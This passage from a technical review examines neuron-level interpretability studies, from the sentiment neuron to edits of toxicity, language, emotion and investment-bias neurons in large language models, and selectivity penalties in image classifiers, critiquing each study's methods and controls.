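The best-known unit of this period came from a language model, which writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained an LSTM with 4,096 units to predict the next byte (roughly one character in English) in 82 million Amazon product reviews. They gave it no labels for whether a review was favourable.

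They then trained a simple classifier to predict from the network's final activations whether a review was positive or negative. The classifier relied on surprisingly few units, one of which closely tracked sentiment. On IMDB film reviews, a threshold on this unit alone gave 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues concluded that this single unit held almost all of the network's information about sentiment.

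Their classifier was likely to single out a few units even if many carried information about sentiment, because it used an L1 penalty. As Sajjad and colleagues explain, this penalty concentrates the weight on very few units and sets most other weights to zero. If ten units carry the same information, the classifier may use only one of them. A large weight on one unit therefore doesn't show that the others carry no information about sentiment.

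Radford and colleagues tested whether the unit affected the text by fixing it at 1 or −1 at every step while the network wrote new reviews. One review written with the unit at 1 began "Best hammock ever!", and one written with it at −1 called its product "A waste of time and money." OpenAI's announcement, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron*, calls this a "direct dial" for sentiment.

The published evidence that setting the sentiment unit's value controls the tone of generated reviews is five sample reviews at each setting. Radford and colleagues did not count how many reviews had the intended sentiment, or try setting other units. Some of the negative samples also contain praise, such as "Great little item". They suggest that this may reflect the training data, which had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. The samples make it likely that the unit influences tone, but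 they don't show how reliably it does so.

### Removing the sentiment neuron

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested whether the sentiment neuron held nearly all the information about sentiment. They trained new classifiers on the same language model's activations, with and without that neuron, and compared their accuracy on four sets of reviews.

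| Units available to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Short film reviews | Amazon reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Sentiment neuron only | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Leaving out the sentiment neuron lowered accuracy by at most 0.66 points, and on the Stanford set accuracy rose slightly. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on that set, each using 100 randomly chosen units. Most did better than the sentiment neuron alone. This is a fair test of the claim that one unit holds almost all the information, even though it compares 100 units with one. Some other single units also did almost as well as the sentiment neuron.

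Donnelly and Roegiest retrained the language model from scratch and again found a strongly predictive unit, this time with its sign reversed, so the unit's appearance was not an accident of one training run.

Donnelly and Roegiest removed the sentiment neuron only from the inputs to a separate classifier, which they then trained from scratch. Their result shows that the other units contain enough information to detect sentiment, but the language model might still depend on the sentiment neuron when it writes. Leavitt and Morcos describe this study as showing that ablating the neuron has little effect on the network's ability to detect sentiment, although Donnelly and Roegiest did not remove it from the language model.

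Retraining a classifier can hide how strongly the original one depended on particular units. In a separate test, Dalvi and colleagues trained a classifier to predict English parts of speech from all the units of a translation network, with 93.5% accuracy. When they zeroed all but the lowest-ranked 10% of units, its accuracy fell to 15.8%. A new classifier trained on that same 10% reached 80.6%. Those units carried the information, but the first classifier had learned to get it from others.

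### Why both results can be true

Radford and colleagues set the unit to chosen values to find out whether it could change the output. Removing a unit instead tests whether the network depends on it. A unit can easily be able to change the output even when the network does not depend on it.

Suppose the tone of the next sentence depends on a score

$$s = wa + r,$$

where $a$ is the sentiment neuron's activation, $w$ is its weight and $r$ is the combined contribution of all the other units. A positive score gives a favourable sentence. In the middle of a favourable review, let $a = 1$, $w = 5$ and $r = 4$, so the score is 9. Removing the unit leaves a score of 4, and the sentence is still favourable. Forcing the unit to −1 gives −5 + 4 = −1, and the sentence turns critical. Both results occur whenever $r$ is positive but smaller than $w$.

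Part of the difference is that removal changes the activation from 1 to 0, while forcing it to −1 changes it by twice as much. Generating text should add to the effect, because the network's output becomes part of its input. At the start of a review, the other units have little text to respond to, so $r$ is probably small. Once the generated text contains a complaint, the other sentiment units should also become negative and push the output in the same direction as the forced unit.

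Conversely, a network may depend on a unit that does not give useful control over its output. Erasing the top-ranked units in the translation networks, including those for word position, badly damaged the translations, but this doesn't show that setting those units to other values would change the text predictably.

Running both tests on the same unit would settle the matter. For the sentiment neuron, that would mean fixing it at zero while the language model generates reviews, then counting how many are favourable and how many critical. Neither Radford and colleagues nor Donnelly and Roegiest report doing this. Anthony Bau and colleagues don't report what happens to a verb's tense when they set only the tense unit to zero.

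## Neuron edits in large language models

Researchers have run both kinds of test on groups of neurons in large language models. They have removed, damped or activated neurons associated with birds, toxic language, French, anger and a preference for buying shares. Several of the most striking recent results come from neurons that researchers did not choose for their selectivity, so how the neurons were chosen matters as much as the effect of editing them.

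### What a feed-forward neuron reads and writes

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer updates it by adding its output. As in a vision transformer, attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. In large language models, "neuron" usually means a unit in one of these feed-forward networks.

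A neuron reads the stream by taking a weighted sum of its numbers, like any other unit, and an activation function $f$ pushes negative sums to zero or close to it. The neuron writes by multiplying its activation by a second list of weights and adding the result to the stream. If $x$ is the stream, $r_j$ holds neuron $j$'s reading weights and $o_j$ its writing weights, then

$$a_j = f(r_j \cdot x), \qquad x_{\text{new}} = x + \sum_j a_j\, o_j.$$

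The writing weights $o_j$ are the neuron's outgoing weights, which selectivity scores ignore.

Many newer models, including Llama and Mistral, multiply $f(r_j \cdot x)$ by a second reading of the stream. This second factor can be negative, so a neuron can add its writing weights to the stream on one token and subtract them on another. *Language-Specific Neurons* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) counts a neuron as active whenever the first factor is above zero, regardless of whether the neuron adds or subtracts its weights.

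Researchers don't agree on how many neurons a model has. Tang and colleagues count about 352,000 in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024) count 1,359,872 in the same model in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*. Their total matches the number of outputs of all the weight matrices in the model's layers, including those in attention. An edit to "0.1% of neurons" can therefore mean different things in two studies.

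### Forcing on neurons for a concept

Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2021), in *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models*, looked for units in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, that respond to particular concepts. For each concept, they collected 100 to 1,000 sentences that contained it and a larger set that did not. They recorded each unit's highest activation in each sentence and ranked the units by average precision, a measure of how well these values separated the two sets. They then fixed the top units, on every token, at their average peak across the sentences with the concept.

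In one example, the researchers forced units for "bird" to be active while the larger of two GPT-2 versions continued the phrase "Once upon a time". With 40 units, the text was about treasures and a horse. With 60, it mentioned house sparrows, and with 200, it broke down into repetitions of the word "bird". The model has 414,720 units by their count, so 200 is about 0.05% of the total. The method could also distinguish two meanings of a word, such as "lead" in a race and "lead" the metal.

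To measure the effect more carefully for gender, the researchers used 1,037 openings such as "The nurse said that" and forced on more and more units for "woman" or "man" until the smaller GPT-2 was as likely to write "she" or "her" as "he" or "his". This took a median of about 15 units for "woman" and 4 for "man". Occupations with a stronger initial bias generally needed more units.

To measure side effects, they used perplexity, which shows how poorly a language model predicts a text. A perplexity of 6 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens. At the point of equal probability for "woman", the edited model's text had a median perplexity of 69.5, compared with 85.4 for a rival method that uses a second network to adjust the output.

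Suau and colleagues compared the top 30 units with lower-ranked groups of 30 and with ten random sets of 30. The top 30 had the largest effect, but the comparison covered only two openings, one about a nurse and one about a doctor. The effect mostly shrank further down the ranking, then grew again for units 121 to 150 with one opening and 91 to 120 with the other. Ranking by average precision therefore placed some units that were good for controlling the model too low.

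Suau and colleagues reported that setting the same kind of units to zero did not remove a concept, but they gave no figures. Redundancy could explain why the concept remained, as in the sentiment example.

### Damping neurons for toxic language

Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024) returned to the problem of removal in *Whispering Experts*, this time with quantitative results. They scored neurons on 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments from Wikipedia. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment activates the neuron more than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. It ranges from 0.5 for a neuron that does no better than chance to 1 for one that separates the two groups perfectly.

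In MPT-7B, zeroing a small set of top-ranked neurons reduced toxicity slightly, but zeroing more than 2,000 raised both perplexity and toxicity. Halving the activations worked better, and the best combination of set size and dampening strength cut toxicity by a factor of 2.3 while raising perplexity by 0.92. Halving random sets of neurons raised perplexity but hardly changed toxicity. This is a fairly strong control because the rise in perplexity shows that the random neurons affected the model's output.

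The researchers then used selectivity to set the dose. Their final method, AURA, multiplies the activation of every neuron that scores above 0.5 by

$$\alpha = 2\,(1 - \text{AUROC}).$$

A neuron with a score of 0.6 keeps 80% of its activation, one with 0.75 keeps half, and a perfect detector keeps none. The table compares AURA with zeroing in four of the seven models. Toxicity is measured on the models' continuations of about 5,000 prompts, and perplexity on Wikipedia text.

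| Model | Toxicity, unedited | Toxicity, zeroed | Toxicity, AURA | Perplexity, unedited | Perplexity, zeroed | Perplexity, AURA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 0.382 | 0.346 | 0.180 | 9.00 | 8.99 | 9.52 |
| MPT-7B | 0.333 | 0.290 | 0.187 | 5.98 | 6.04 | 6.32 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.379 | 0.131 | 0.218 | 5.98 | 7.92 | 7.96 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.380 | 0.103 | 0.173 | 6.24 | 6.78 | 6.96 |

Suau and colleagues present AURA as better overall than zeroing neurons, and it was better in five of the seven models. In Llama 2 and Mistral, zeroing reduced toxicity more. In Llama 2, zeroing also lowered the average score on five common-sense tests from 53.1% to 48.9%, while AURA lowered it only to 52.9%. In Mistral, zeroing barely lowered the score. The comparison somewhat favours zeroing, because the researchers tuned the number of zeroed neurons for each model, whereas AURA has nothing to tune.

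They suggest that Mistral may respond differently because of the second reading in newer feed-forward networks. Whatever the cause, their earlier conclusion that zeroing does not remove a concept doesn't hold for every model.

AURA also halved toxicity on average when a model was instructed to be toxic. It failed on some instructions to be unethical or foolish, possibly because the Wikipedia comments used to score the neurons did not cover such behaviour.

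### Removing a language

Languages are a convenient test for neuron edits because it is easy to label text by language and to check which language a model writes. Tang and colleagues used the entropy score, which is low when a neuron is active mostly in one or two languages. They ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language through each model and took the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. They also excluded neurons that were rarely active. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, a neuron had to be active on 51.5% or more of the tokens in at least one language.

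This gave about 23,000 neurons out of 2.29 million. English had only 836, while each of the other languages had between 4,980 and 6,154. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) also found the fewest for English in every model it tested. Both studies suggest that English has fewer because it dominates the training data, so it may rely on neurons that other languages also use.

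Tang and colleagues set each language's neurons to zero and had GPT-4 rate the model's answers to general questions from 1 to 10. The table shows the change in average rating from the unedited model.

| Neurons removed | Chinese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Indonesian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.12 | +0.03 | −0.16 | −0.17 | +0.26 | +0.13 |
| Chinese | −1.84 | −0.63 | −0.55 | −0.06 | −0.60 | −0.55 |
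| French | −0.61 | −1.69 | −1.22 | −0.69 | −0.57 | −0.10 |
| Spanish | −0.79 | −1.62 | −1.50 | −0.56 | −0.82 | −0.30 |
| Vietnamese | −0.37 | −1.00 | −1.02 | −0.96 | −0.57 | −0.12 |
| Indonesian | −0.63 | −1.09 | −0.84 | −0.49 | −1.32 | −0.06 |
| Japanese | −1.09 | −0.50 | −0.44 | −0.21 | −0.79 | −1.02 |

Each language's rating fell most when the researchers removed that language's own neurons, so the entropy score did find neurons that mattered for each language. But removing the Spanish neurons lowered the French rating more than the Spanish one, and removing the Vietnamese neurons did slightly more harm to French and Spanish than to Vietnamese. Different starting points explain part of this, since Japanese began at 2.86 and had less room to fall than Chinese, which began at 4.30, but the side effects are still large.

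Tang and colleagues describe the effects on other languages as negligible, but they were referring to perplexity, where the damage was more specific. A model can probably still predict the next word of a French article fairly well while giving noticeably worse answers in French.

Random neurons are a weak control here because they would usually be much less active than the chosen ones, whose rate of activity had to reach at least the 95th percentile of all the rates in the model. For a more useful comparison, the researchers removed neurons chosen only because they were active more than 95% of the time in a language. This did not clearly damage that language more than others, which suggests that low entropy matters and not just high activity.

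### Choosing the output language

Tang and colleagues also raised language neurons to their average activation for a language, to stop Llama 2 from answering in the wrong language. The share of answers in the right language rose from 70% to 96% on average across six languages, and from 40% to 99% in Indonesian. They call the improvement in quality remarkable too, but the average rating rose by only 0.16 points and the Vietnamese rating fell. Removing random neurons had changed single ratings by up to 0.26 points, and only the Spanish gain of 0.51 is clearly larger than that.

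Kojima and colleagues ranked units by average precision, using 500 short texts in each of six languages. They selected the top 1,000 units and the bottom 1,000, whose activation tends to be lower in the chosen language than in the others. They fixed each of these units at its median activation for that language and generated 100 texts without a prompt. The table shows the percentage of texts in the chosen language, averaged over the six languages.

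| Model | Unedited | Top 1,000 fixed | Bottom 1,000 fixed | Both fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM, 564 million parameters | 9.3 | 80.3 | 38.5 | 88.3 |
| BLOOM, 1.7 billion | 12.3 | 55.0 | 59.5 | 92.7 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 14.5 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 35.7 |

BLOOM generated 1% of its texts in Chinese when the top units for Chinese were fixed, and 89% when the bottom units were fixed. A score based only on higher activation would count the bottom units as unselective, so a search using it would have missed them.

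The result may be weaker in Llama 2 partly because 2,000 units are only 0.15% of its units, compared with 0.9% of XGLM's. Fixing more units generally helped until somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000, after which the text started to become incoherent.

The edit had more effect on Llama 2 when the prompt asked for a translation "into a target language" without naming one. German output rose from 0% to 66%, and the BLEU score for translation quality rose from 2.6 to 17.7. XGLM and BLOOM sometimes switched language without translating the sentence. XGLM, for instance, tended to write the word "Deutsch".

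Asking for German in the prompt worked better. The unedited Llama 2 then wrote German 96% of the time and scored 32.8. Fixing the German units as well raised the share of German output to 99% but lowered the score to 24.4. Fixing units for other languages usually did not override the prompt. The exception was a prompt asking for Japanese, where fixing the Chinese units produced Chinese 96% of the time. Kojima and colleagues suggest this is because Japanese and Chinese share more units in that model than other language pairs do.

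### Why language neurons don't improve performance

In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested whether turning up the neurons for a language, such as Hindi, improves a model's performance in that language. They trained Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo on a task in English, then tested them in other languages while fixing each test language's neurons at various values.

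On a task that involves judging whether one sentence follows from another, the best edit raised accuracy by 0.6 points, and many edits lowered it. On question answering, the result depended heavily on how the researchers had chosen the neurons. The table shows the percentage of Llama 3.1's answers that were exactly correct.

| Neurons chosen by | Test language | Unedited | Fixed at mean | Fixed at zero |
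|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Vietnamese | 41 | 40 | 32 |
| Entropy | Hindi | 38 | 40 | 23 |
| Entropy | Chinese | 56 | 10 | 33 |
| Percentile | Vietnamese | 41 | 39 | 42 |
| Percentile | Hindi | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Percentile | Chinese | 56 | 61 | 55 |

Mondal and colleagues conclude that zeroing language neurons does not significantly harm performance. Their table supports this for the neurons they chose by percentile, but zeroing those they chose by entropy lowered performance by 9 to 23 points in Llama 3.1 and by 16 to 33 points in Mistral Nemo.

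The percentile score is also hard to interpret. It is meant to measure how often a neuron's activation exceeds its own 90th percentile in a language, but every neuron does that about 10% of the time by definition. The accompanying text suggests that the threshold comes from a wider set of activations. Even with such a threshold, the score does not compare languages, so it could select a neuron that is equally active in all of them. The two methods chose largely different neurons, which would explain much of the difference between the two halves of the table.

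The value used to turn neurons off also mattered. When the percentile-chosen neurons in Mistral Nemo were fixed at their 10th-percentile values instead of zero, the model gave no exactly correct answers in any of the three languages.

The main conclusion, that these edits don't reliably improve performance, is well supported. Training only the language neurons did not help either, and training random neurons gave similar results. Mondal and colleagues attribute this to neurons that serve several purposes at once. Another, simpler reason may be that a Hindi question already activates the Hindi neurons, so forcing them on mostly repeats information the model already has from the input and doesn't supply missing vocabulary or reasoning.

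A search for selective neurons may also miss those that carry information from one language to another. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) describes neurons that move the residual stream between a language's own region and a region that languages share. Many of those neurons are not specific to any language. *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages* (2025) explores whether neurons that two languages share can support transfer between them.

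### Emotion neurons chosen by contribution

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, looked for neurons that make a model write in an emotional tone. They told Llama 3.2, in a version with 3 billion parameters, to react to everyday events with anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise or disgust. From the residual stream, they calculated a direction for each emotion in each layer, by averaging how the stream differed from its mean across all six. They then scored neuron $j$ by its contribution to the direction $v$:

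$$c_j = a_j\,(o_j \cdot v).$$

This formula differs from selectivity because it includes the writing weights. A neuron with an activation of 6 and an alignment $o_j \cdot v$ of 0.1 contributes 0.6, while one with an activation of 2 and an alignment of 0.5 contributes 1. The formula also doesn't require a neuron to be more active for one emotion than for another.

Removing the top two to four neurons in each of the model's 28 layers (56 to 112 neurons in total) caused most of the fall in the emotion score. Removing up to 128 per layer lowered the score only slightly more. Removing random neurons had almost no effect.

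However, the emotion score measures how far the residual stream points in the emotion directions, and the researchers chose these neurons because they push it that way. Removing them was therefore almost bound to lower the score. The test does not show how much less angry or sad the model's replies became.

The early levelling-off is also weaker in a second model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. Its emotion scores changed as follows:

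| Neurons removed per layer | Anger | Fear | Happiness | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −171 | −131 | −260 | −0.4 |
| 128 | −657 | −549 | −636 | −10 |
| 512 | −837 | −740 | −796 | −42 |

The claim that a few neurons dominate emotional expression fits Llama better than Qwen, although Wang and colleagues say that both models show the same pattern. In Qwen, removing the first few neurons did more damage than removing the same number later on, but across the six emotions, removing four per layer did only 24% to 41% of the damage of removing 128.

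To control the tone of the text, the researchers added activations typical of an emotion to a set of neurons and attention heads, the parts of an attention layer that act separately. Llama then expressed the intended emotion in 99.65% of replies, compared with 98.96% when they asked for it. In Qwen, the same method at double strength succeeded in 66% of cases, compared with about 92% for asking. It produced disgust every time but anger only 18% of the time.

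Wang and colleagues also describe an earlier study, by Jaewook Lee and others, that picked emotion neurons by their activation patterns. Masking those neurons had inconsistent or trivial effects. That study tested whether models recognise emotions, so it doesn't directly contradict the later one, but selecting neurons by activity failed in this case.

### One neuron for buying or selling

In *Your AI, On a Dial*, Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026) used a single neuron to change how readily a model recommends buying shares. They gave five models equal amounts of good and bad news about 427 companies and made them choose between "buy" and "sell". The bias score is the number of buys minus the number of sells, divided by the total, so it runs from −1 to 1.

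The researchers first used gradients to estimate which neurons most influenced the choice between "buy" and "sell", rather than looking for a neuron that responds to good news. Then they changed each candidate neuron's activation by different amounts and kept the neuron that most accurately produced a desired bias on companies they had not used for tuning. The final edit adds a constant to that neuron's activation on every token.

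In all five models, the bias moved steadily in one direction as the constant added to the neuron increased. In four of them, the edit could move the model nearly all the way from always selling to always buying. Qwen3-8B started with a bias of +0.575, and subtracting 11.44 from one neuron brought it to −0.010. Editing other neurons worked nearly as well. In Qwen3-8B, each of the four best candidates covered the full range, so the chosen neuron is a convenient place to edit but probably not the only source of the bias.

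The side effects look small on general tests. On seven benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and finance, no score fell by more than 1.6 percentage points. The edited models still responded to the balance of good and bad news.

In DeepSeek-R1-14B, however, many of the changes in individual decisions had nothing to do with the intended correction. If a share $b$ of decisions switches from buy to sell and a share $s$ switches the other way, the bias falls by $2(b - s)$. The bias fell by only 0.085, which required a net 4% of decisions to switch to selling, but 21.1% of decisions changed. About 13% must therefore have switched from buy to sell and 8% from sell to buy. By the same calculation, almost every change in Qwen3-8B was in the intended direction.

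DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before giving a decision, so perhaps any small disturbance can change the decision in a close case. Shifting a random neuron by a similar amount would show how many decisions change regardless of which neuron is edited, but Park and colleagues report no such control.

The amount to subtract also depended on the task. When Qwen3-8B had to search company earnings calls before deciding, the researchers needed to subtract 34.42 to make it neutral, three times as much as before. The same edit made its search queries and final reports focus more on risks. Other researchers have reported single neurons that affect whether a model refuses a request.

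### Neurons that are enough to fix an output

*WASD* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looks for a small set of neurons that is sufficient for a particular output, meaning that forcing them on keeps the model's next token the same even when the prompt is altered. The method ranks candidate neurons by their average contribution to the output, adds those that make the token more stable, and stops when the token stays the same in 90% of the altered prompts. It then removes any unnecessary neuron from the set.

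In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, an average of 1.5 neurons was enough for a sentiment task and 2.8 for completing factual statements. The token stayed the same in about 92% of tests, but that figure mostly reflects the 90% stopping rule, so the small number of neurons is the more interesting result. Forcing the ten largest contributors on, without the search, preserved the token in only 31% of sentiment tests and 50% of factual ones.

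Yu and colleagues used Circuit Tracer, a tool from Anthropic that replaces parts of a model with more readable components trained to imitate them. Their "neurons" appear to be units of those components, so they are not quite the same as the feed-forward neurons in the other studies.

The method also sets each neuron to an extreme value, 6.5 times the highest activation recorded for that neuron across the altered prompts. At that strength, a neuron whose output weights promote a certain word may make the model produce it in almost any context, including ones where the model would normally rely on other neurons. Yu and colleagues themselves warn that too high a multiplier would only show which output a single neuron promotes.

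The researchers also used the method to make Gemma complete English sentences in Chinese. Editing neurons found with four Chinese prompts produced Chinese in 89.4% of cases, compared with 60.4% for prompting. They did not measure how selective these neurons were for Chinese, so the result doesn't show whether a selectivity score would have found them.

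## Training experiments that raise or lower selectivity

Removing a selective unit from a trained network shows what the network loses without it, but not whether the network could have learned to do just as well without selective units. To find out, Leavitt and Morcos trained image classifiers from scratch while raising or lowering their units' selectivity, then compared the networks' accuracy. Earlier evidence from training was indirect because it came from techniques such as batch normalization and dropout. In an article about the experiments, Meta AI (2020) asks whether class selectivity is like part of a car's engine or like its exhaust, which accompanies the car's motion but doesn't cause it.

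### A price on selectivity

The loss that a classifier's training minimises is normally the cross-entropy, which is low when the network gives the right class a high probability. Leavitt and Morcos added a second term:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_c y_c \log \hat{y}_c - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}.$$

Here $y_c$ is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, $\hat{y}_c$ is the probability the network gives to class $c$, and $\mu_{SI}$ is the network's mean class selectivity index. The researchers averaged the index within each layer and then across layers, so that the deeper layers, which have more units, would not dominate the mean. They left out the output layer because its units have to be selective for classes.

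When $\alpha$ is negative, selectivity adds to the loss, so training lowers it; a positive $\alpha$ has the opposite effect. The size of $\alpha$ determines how much the cross-entropy can rise before a given change in selectivity stops reducing the total loss. At $\alpha = -1$, lowering the mean index from 0.35 to 0.22 reduces the selectivity term by 0.13, so the total loss falls as long as the cross-entropy rises by less than 0.13.

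The class selectivity index has serious flaws as a description of a unit, but it suits this method because it is differentiable, so the training procedure can calculate how each weight affects it. Leavitt and Morcos found that penalising the index also lowered a second score, the share of a unit's strongest responses that come from a single class.

### Effects on accuracy

For every value of $\alpha$, the researchers trained 20 networks with different random starting weights. They used ResNet20 and a version of VGG16 on CIFAR-10, and ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

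| Network | Mean selectivity, ordinary training | Lowered to | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.35 | 0.22 | +2.0 points |
| ResNet18 | 0.35 | 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet20 | 0.22 | About 0.09 | None |
| ResNet20 | 0.22 | About 0.01 | About −2 points |
| VGG16 | 0.35 | About 0.07 | −0.5 points |
| VGG16 | 0.35 | 0.03 | About −1 point |

The gain in ResNet18, from 51.57% to 53.60%, is far larger than the variation between training runs. But once mean selectivity fell below about 0.10, ResNet18 became less accurate than after ordinary training. Changing selectivity could also slow training. ResNet18 normally took 35 passes through the data to reach 95% of its best accuracy, but up to 51 at moderate values of $\alpha$.

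Raising selectivity lowered the accuracy of all three networks, even at the smallest positive $\alpha$ tested, 0.1. At $\alpha = 5$, ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25%. Any extra term in the loss can lower accuracy by competing with the cross-entropy, so the fairest comparison is between positive and negative values of $\alpha$ of the same size. The networks trained with $\alpha = -2$, which lowers selectivity, were about 6 points more accurate than those trained with $\alpha = 2$.

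Leavitt and Morcos ruled out two other explanations for the harm. In ResNet20, strong positive values left many units permanently inactive, which effectively makes the network smaller. When they switched to an activation function that prevents this, accuracy still collapsed. A unit can also get a high index by responding to only a few pictures, but when ResNet20 had already lost 5 points of accuracy, most of its units were still active on over 80% of pictures.

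The effects also depended on the layer. Lowering selectivity in only the first three layers improved ResNet18 and made little difference to ResNet20. Lowering it in only the last three layers improved ResNet18 by less than half a point and made ResNet20 worse. Class selectivity therefore seems least useful in early layers, where units normally respond to simple patterns that many classes share.

### Selectivity hidden in combinations of units

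Training could reduce the penalty without removing the selective signals from the network. Suppose unit A outputs 1 for cats and 0 for dogs, and unit B does the opposite, so both have an index of 1. Training could replace them with two mixtures, $A' = 2A + B$ and $B' = A + 2B$. Unit A′ then outputs 2 for cats and 1 for dogs, so its index is only 0.33, and B′ has the same index. The next layer can still recover the cat signal exactly, because $2A' - B' = 3A$.

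Leavitt and Morcos first tested whether the penalty had only mixed the units, using canonical correlation analysis, which compares two layers while ignoring any mixing the next layer could undo. If it had, a network trained with the penalty should be about as close to an ordinary network as to another network trained with the same penalty. The ordinary networks were further away at every negative $\alpha$ in ResNet20, and at every one except the weakest, −0.1, in ResNet18. The penalty had therefore done more than mix the units, although a difference between two layers doesn't by itself mean that one is less selective.

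In a second, more direct check, the researchers searched each layer for the set of directions with the highest average selectivity. A stronger penalty lowered this maximum, so selectivity had fallen in combinations of units as well as in single ones. The researchers call the result an upper bound, but the true maximum could be somewhat higher, because the search considered only sets of directions at right angles to one another and might not have found the best set.

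The last two convolutional layers were an exception, because the maximum there hardly changed, however strong the penalty. These layers may have kept their class information by spreading it over combinations of units, which is what the check was meant to rule out. This matters for editing because researchers often look for units to remove in the last convolutional layer, as in the ski resort and bed experiments.

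### Unnecessary but still in use

The experiments show that these classifiers don't need much class selectivity in single units to be accurate. Meta AI goes further, arguing that if a network can recognise cats without cat neurons, researchers shouldn't try to understand networks by focusing on cat neurons. In their position paper, Leavitt and Morcos similarly suggest that class selectivity in single neurons may be "a red herring".

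This doesn't follow for a network that already has selective units. A classifier trained without them is weak evidence about an ordinary one that lost 23 points on youth hostels when researchers removed its bed unit. Anyone editing a network has to work with the units that training produced. The result does undermine the argument that selective units must be important because training produces them so reliably.

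The penalty also applied only to selectivity for whole classes. A unit that detects vertical edges is active on pictures of nearly every class, so even if it never responds to a horizontal edge, its class selectivity index is close to 0 and the penalty has little effect on it. Leavitt and Morcos acknowledge this distinction and cite work by Jumpei Ukita, who found that removing units with a strong preference for one orientation did more damage than removing units with a weak one.

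Their position paper proposes a test that would address both problems. Researchers would remove units selective for a simple feature, such as curves, and check whether accuracy on round objects falls in proportion to each unit's selectivity. They would then remove curve-selective directions that combine several units. If this did more damage, it would show that the network relies more on combinations of units than on single units. Zhou and colleagues' comparison with random directions was a step towards this test, but they did not choose the directions for their selectivity.

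Selectivity also affects accuracy on damaged pictures. In a follow-up, *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) tested the same kind of networks on pictures with blur, noise and similar corruptions. Lowering selectivity raised ResNet18's average accuracy on these pictures from 13.5% to 17%, with improvements for all 15 types of corruption. The benefit remained after the researchers adjusted for differences in accuracy on clean pictures.

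Networks with lower selectivity were, however, easier to fool with adversarial pictures, which an attacker alters slightly to cause as many errors as possible. Leavitt and Morcos think this is because the units in these networks reacted more consistently to small changes in the input. Class selectivity may therefore be unnecessary for ordinary accuracy but still affect how a network fails.

### Selective units early in training

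If classifiers can do without class-selective units, why does ordinary training produce them? In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) looked for an explanation by following ResNet-50, a deeper classifier, as it learned the 1,000 classes of ImageNet over 90 epochs, or passes through the training pictures. The network's convolutional layers form four main modules, numbered 4 to 7 from input to output.

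Selectivity rose sharply in every module during the first epoch. It fell again within a few epochs in modules 4 to 6 but stayed high in module 7. The researchers then removed units from the trained network, either starting with the most selective or in random order. Removing the most selective units first did less damage than random removal in modules 4 to 6, but more damage in module 7.

Repeating the removals at different stages of training showed that selective units in modules 4 and 6 mattered more in the early epochs than later. The trend was less clear in module 5. But even in the early epochs, removing random units from these modules did more damage than removing selective ones.

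Ranadive and colleagues next used the selectivity penalty on modules 4 to 6, switching it on and off at different times. With $\alpha = -20$, the results were as follows:

| Penalty in the first epochs | Penalty afterwards | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Normal |
| No | Yes | Almost normal |
| Yes | No | Low at first, recovered by epoch 20 |
| Yes | Yes | Still low after 60 epochs |

Delaying the penalty by just one epoch avoided nearly all the harm. The researchers conclude that selective units in the first epoch are critical to successful training. The third row of the table weakens that conclusion, because a network that missed the early rise in selectivity caught up once the penalty stopped. The results fit the milder claim that the network needs some period without strong suppression, either early or late in training.

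The penalty was also very large. A mean selectivity of 0.3 would add 6 to the loss, while guessing at random among 1,000 classes gives a cross-entropy of 6.9. At the start of training, lowering selectivity could therefore reduce the loss almost as much as learning to classify. At $\alpha = -1$, the value that helped ResNet18 most in the earlier experiments, suppressing selectivity from the start made little difference. Rewarding selectivity in the first epochs also hurt accuracy. Ranadive and colleagues infer that the network naturally learns about the right amount of selectivity, but perhaps any strong interference at that stage is harmful. Testing an equally strong penalty on an unrelated property would help distinguish these explanations.

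Their explanation for why selective units appear is more speculative. Early in training, the first and last modules have very similar activity, which suggests that the network is still computing something close to a single weighted sum. All layers may then learn crude class detectors together, with later layers relying on those in earlier ones. As the network learns better methods, some of these detectors remain. If this is right, some of the class-selective units found in the middle of a trained classifier will be ones that the network has largely stopped using.

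### Training networks to be easier to edit

Other researchers have changed training to make a unit's responses a better guide to its effects. Gao, Ascoli and Zhao (2019), in *BEAN*, did this for small image classifiers. Their method adds the following penalty for each layer:

$$L_c = \frac{1}{S N^2}\sum_s \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,(h_{s,i} - h_{s,j})^2,$$

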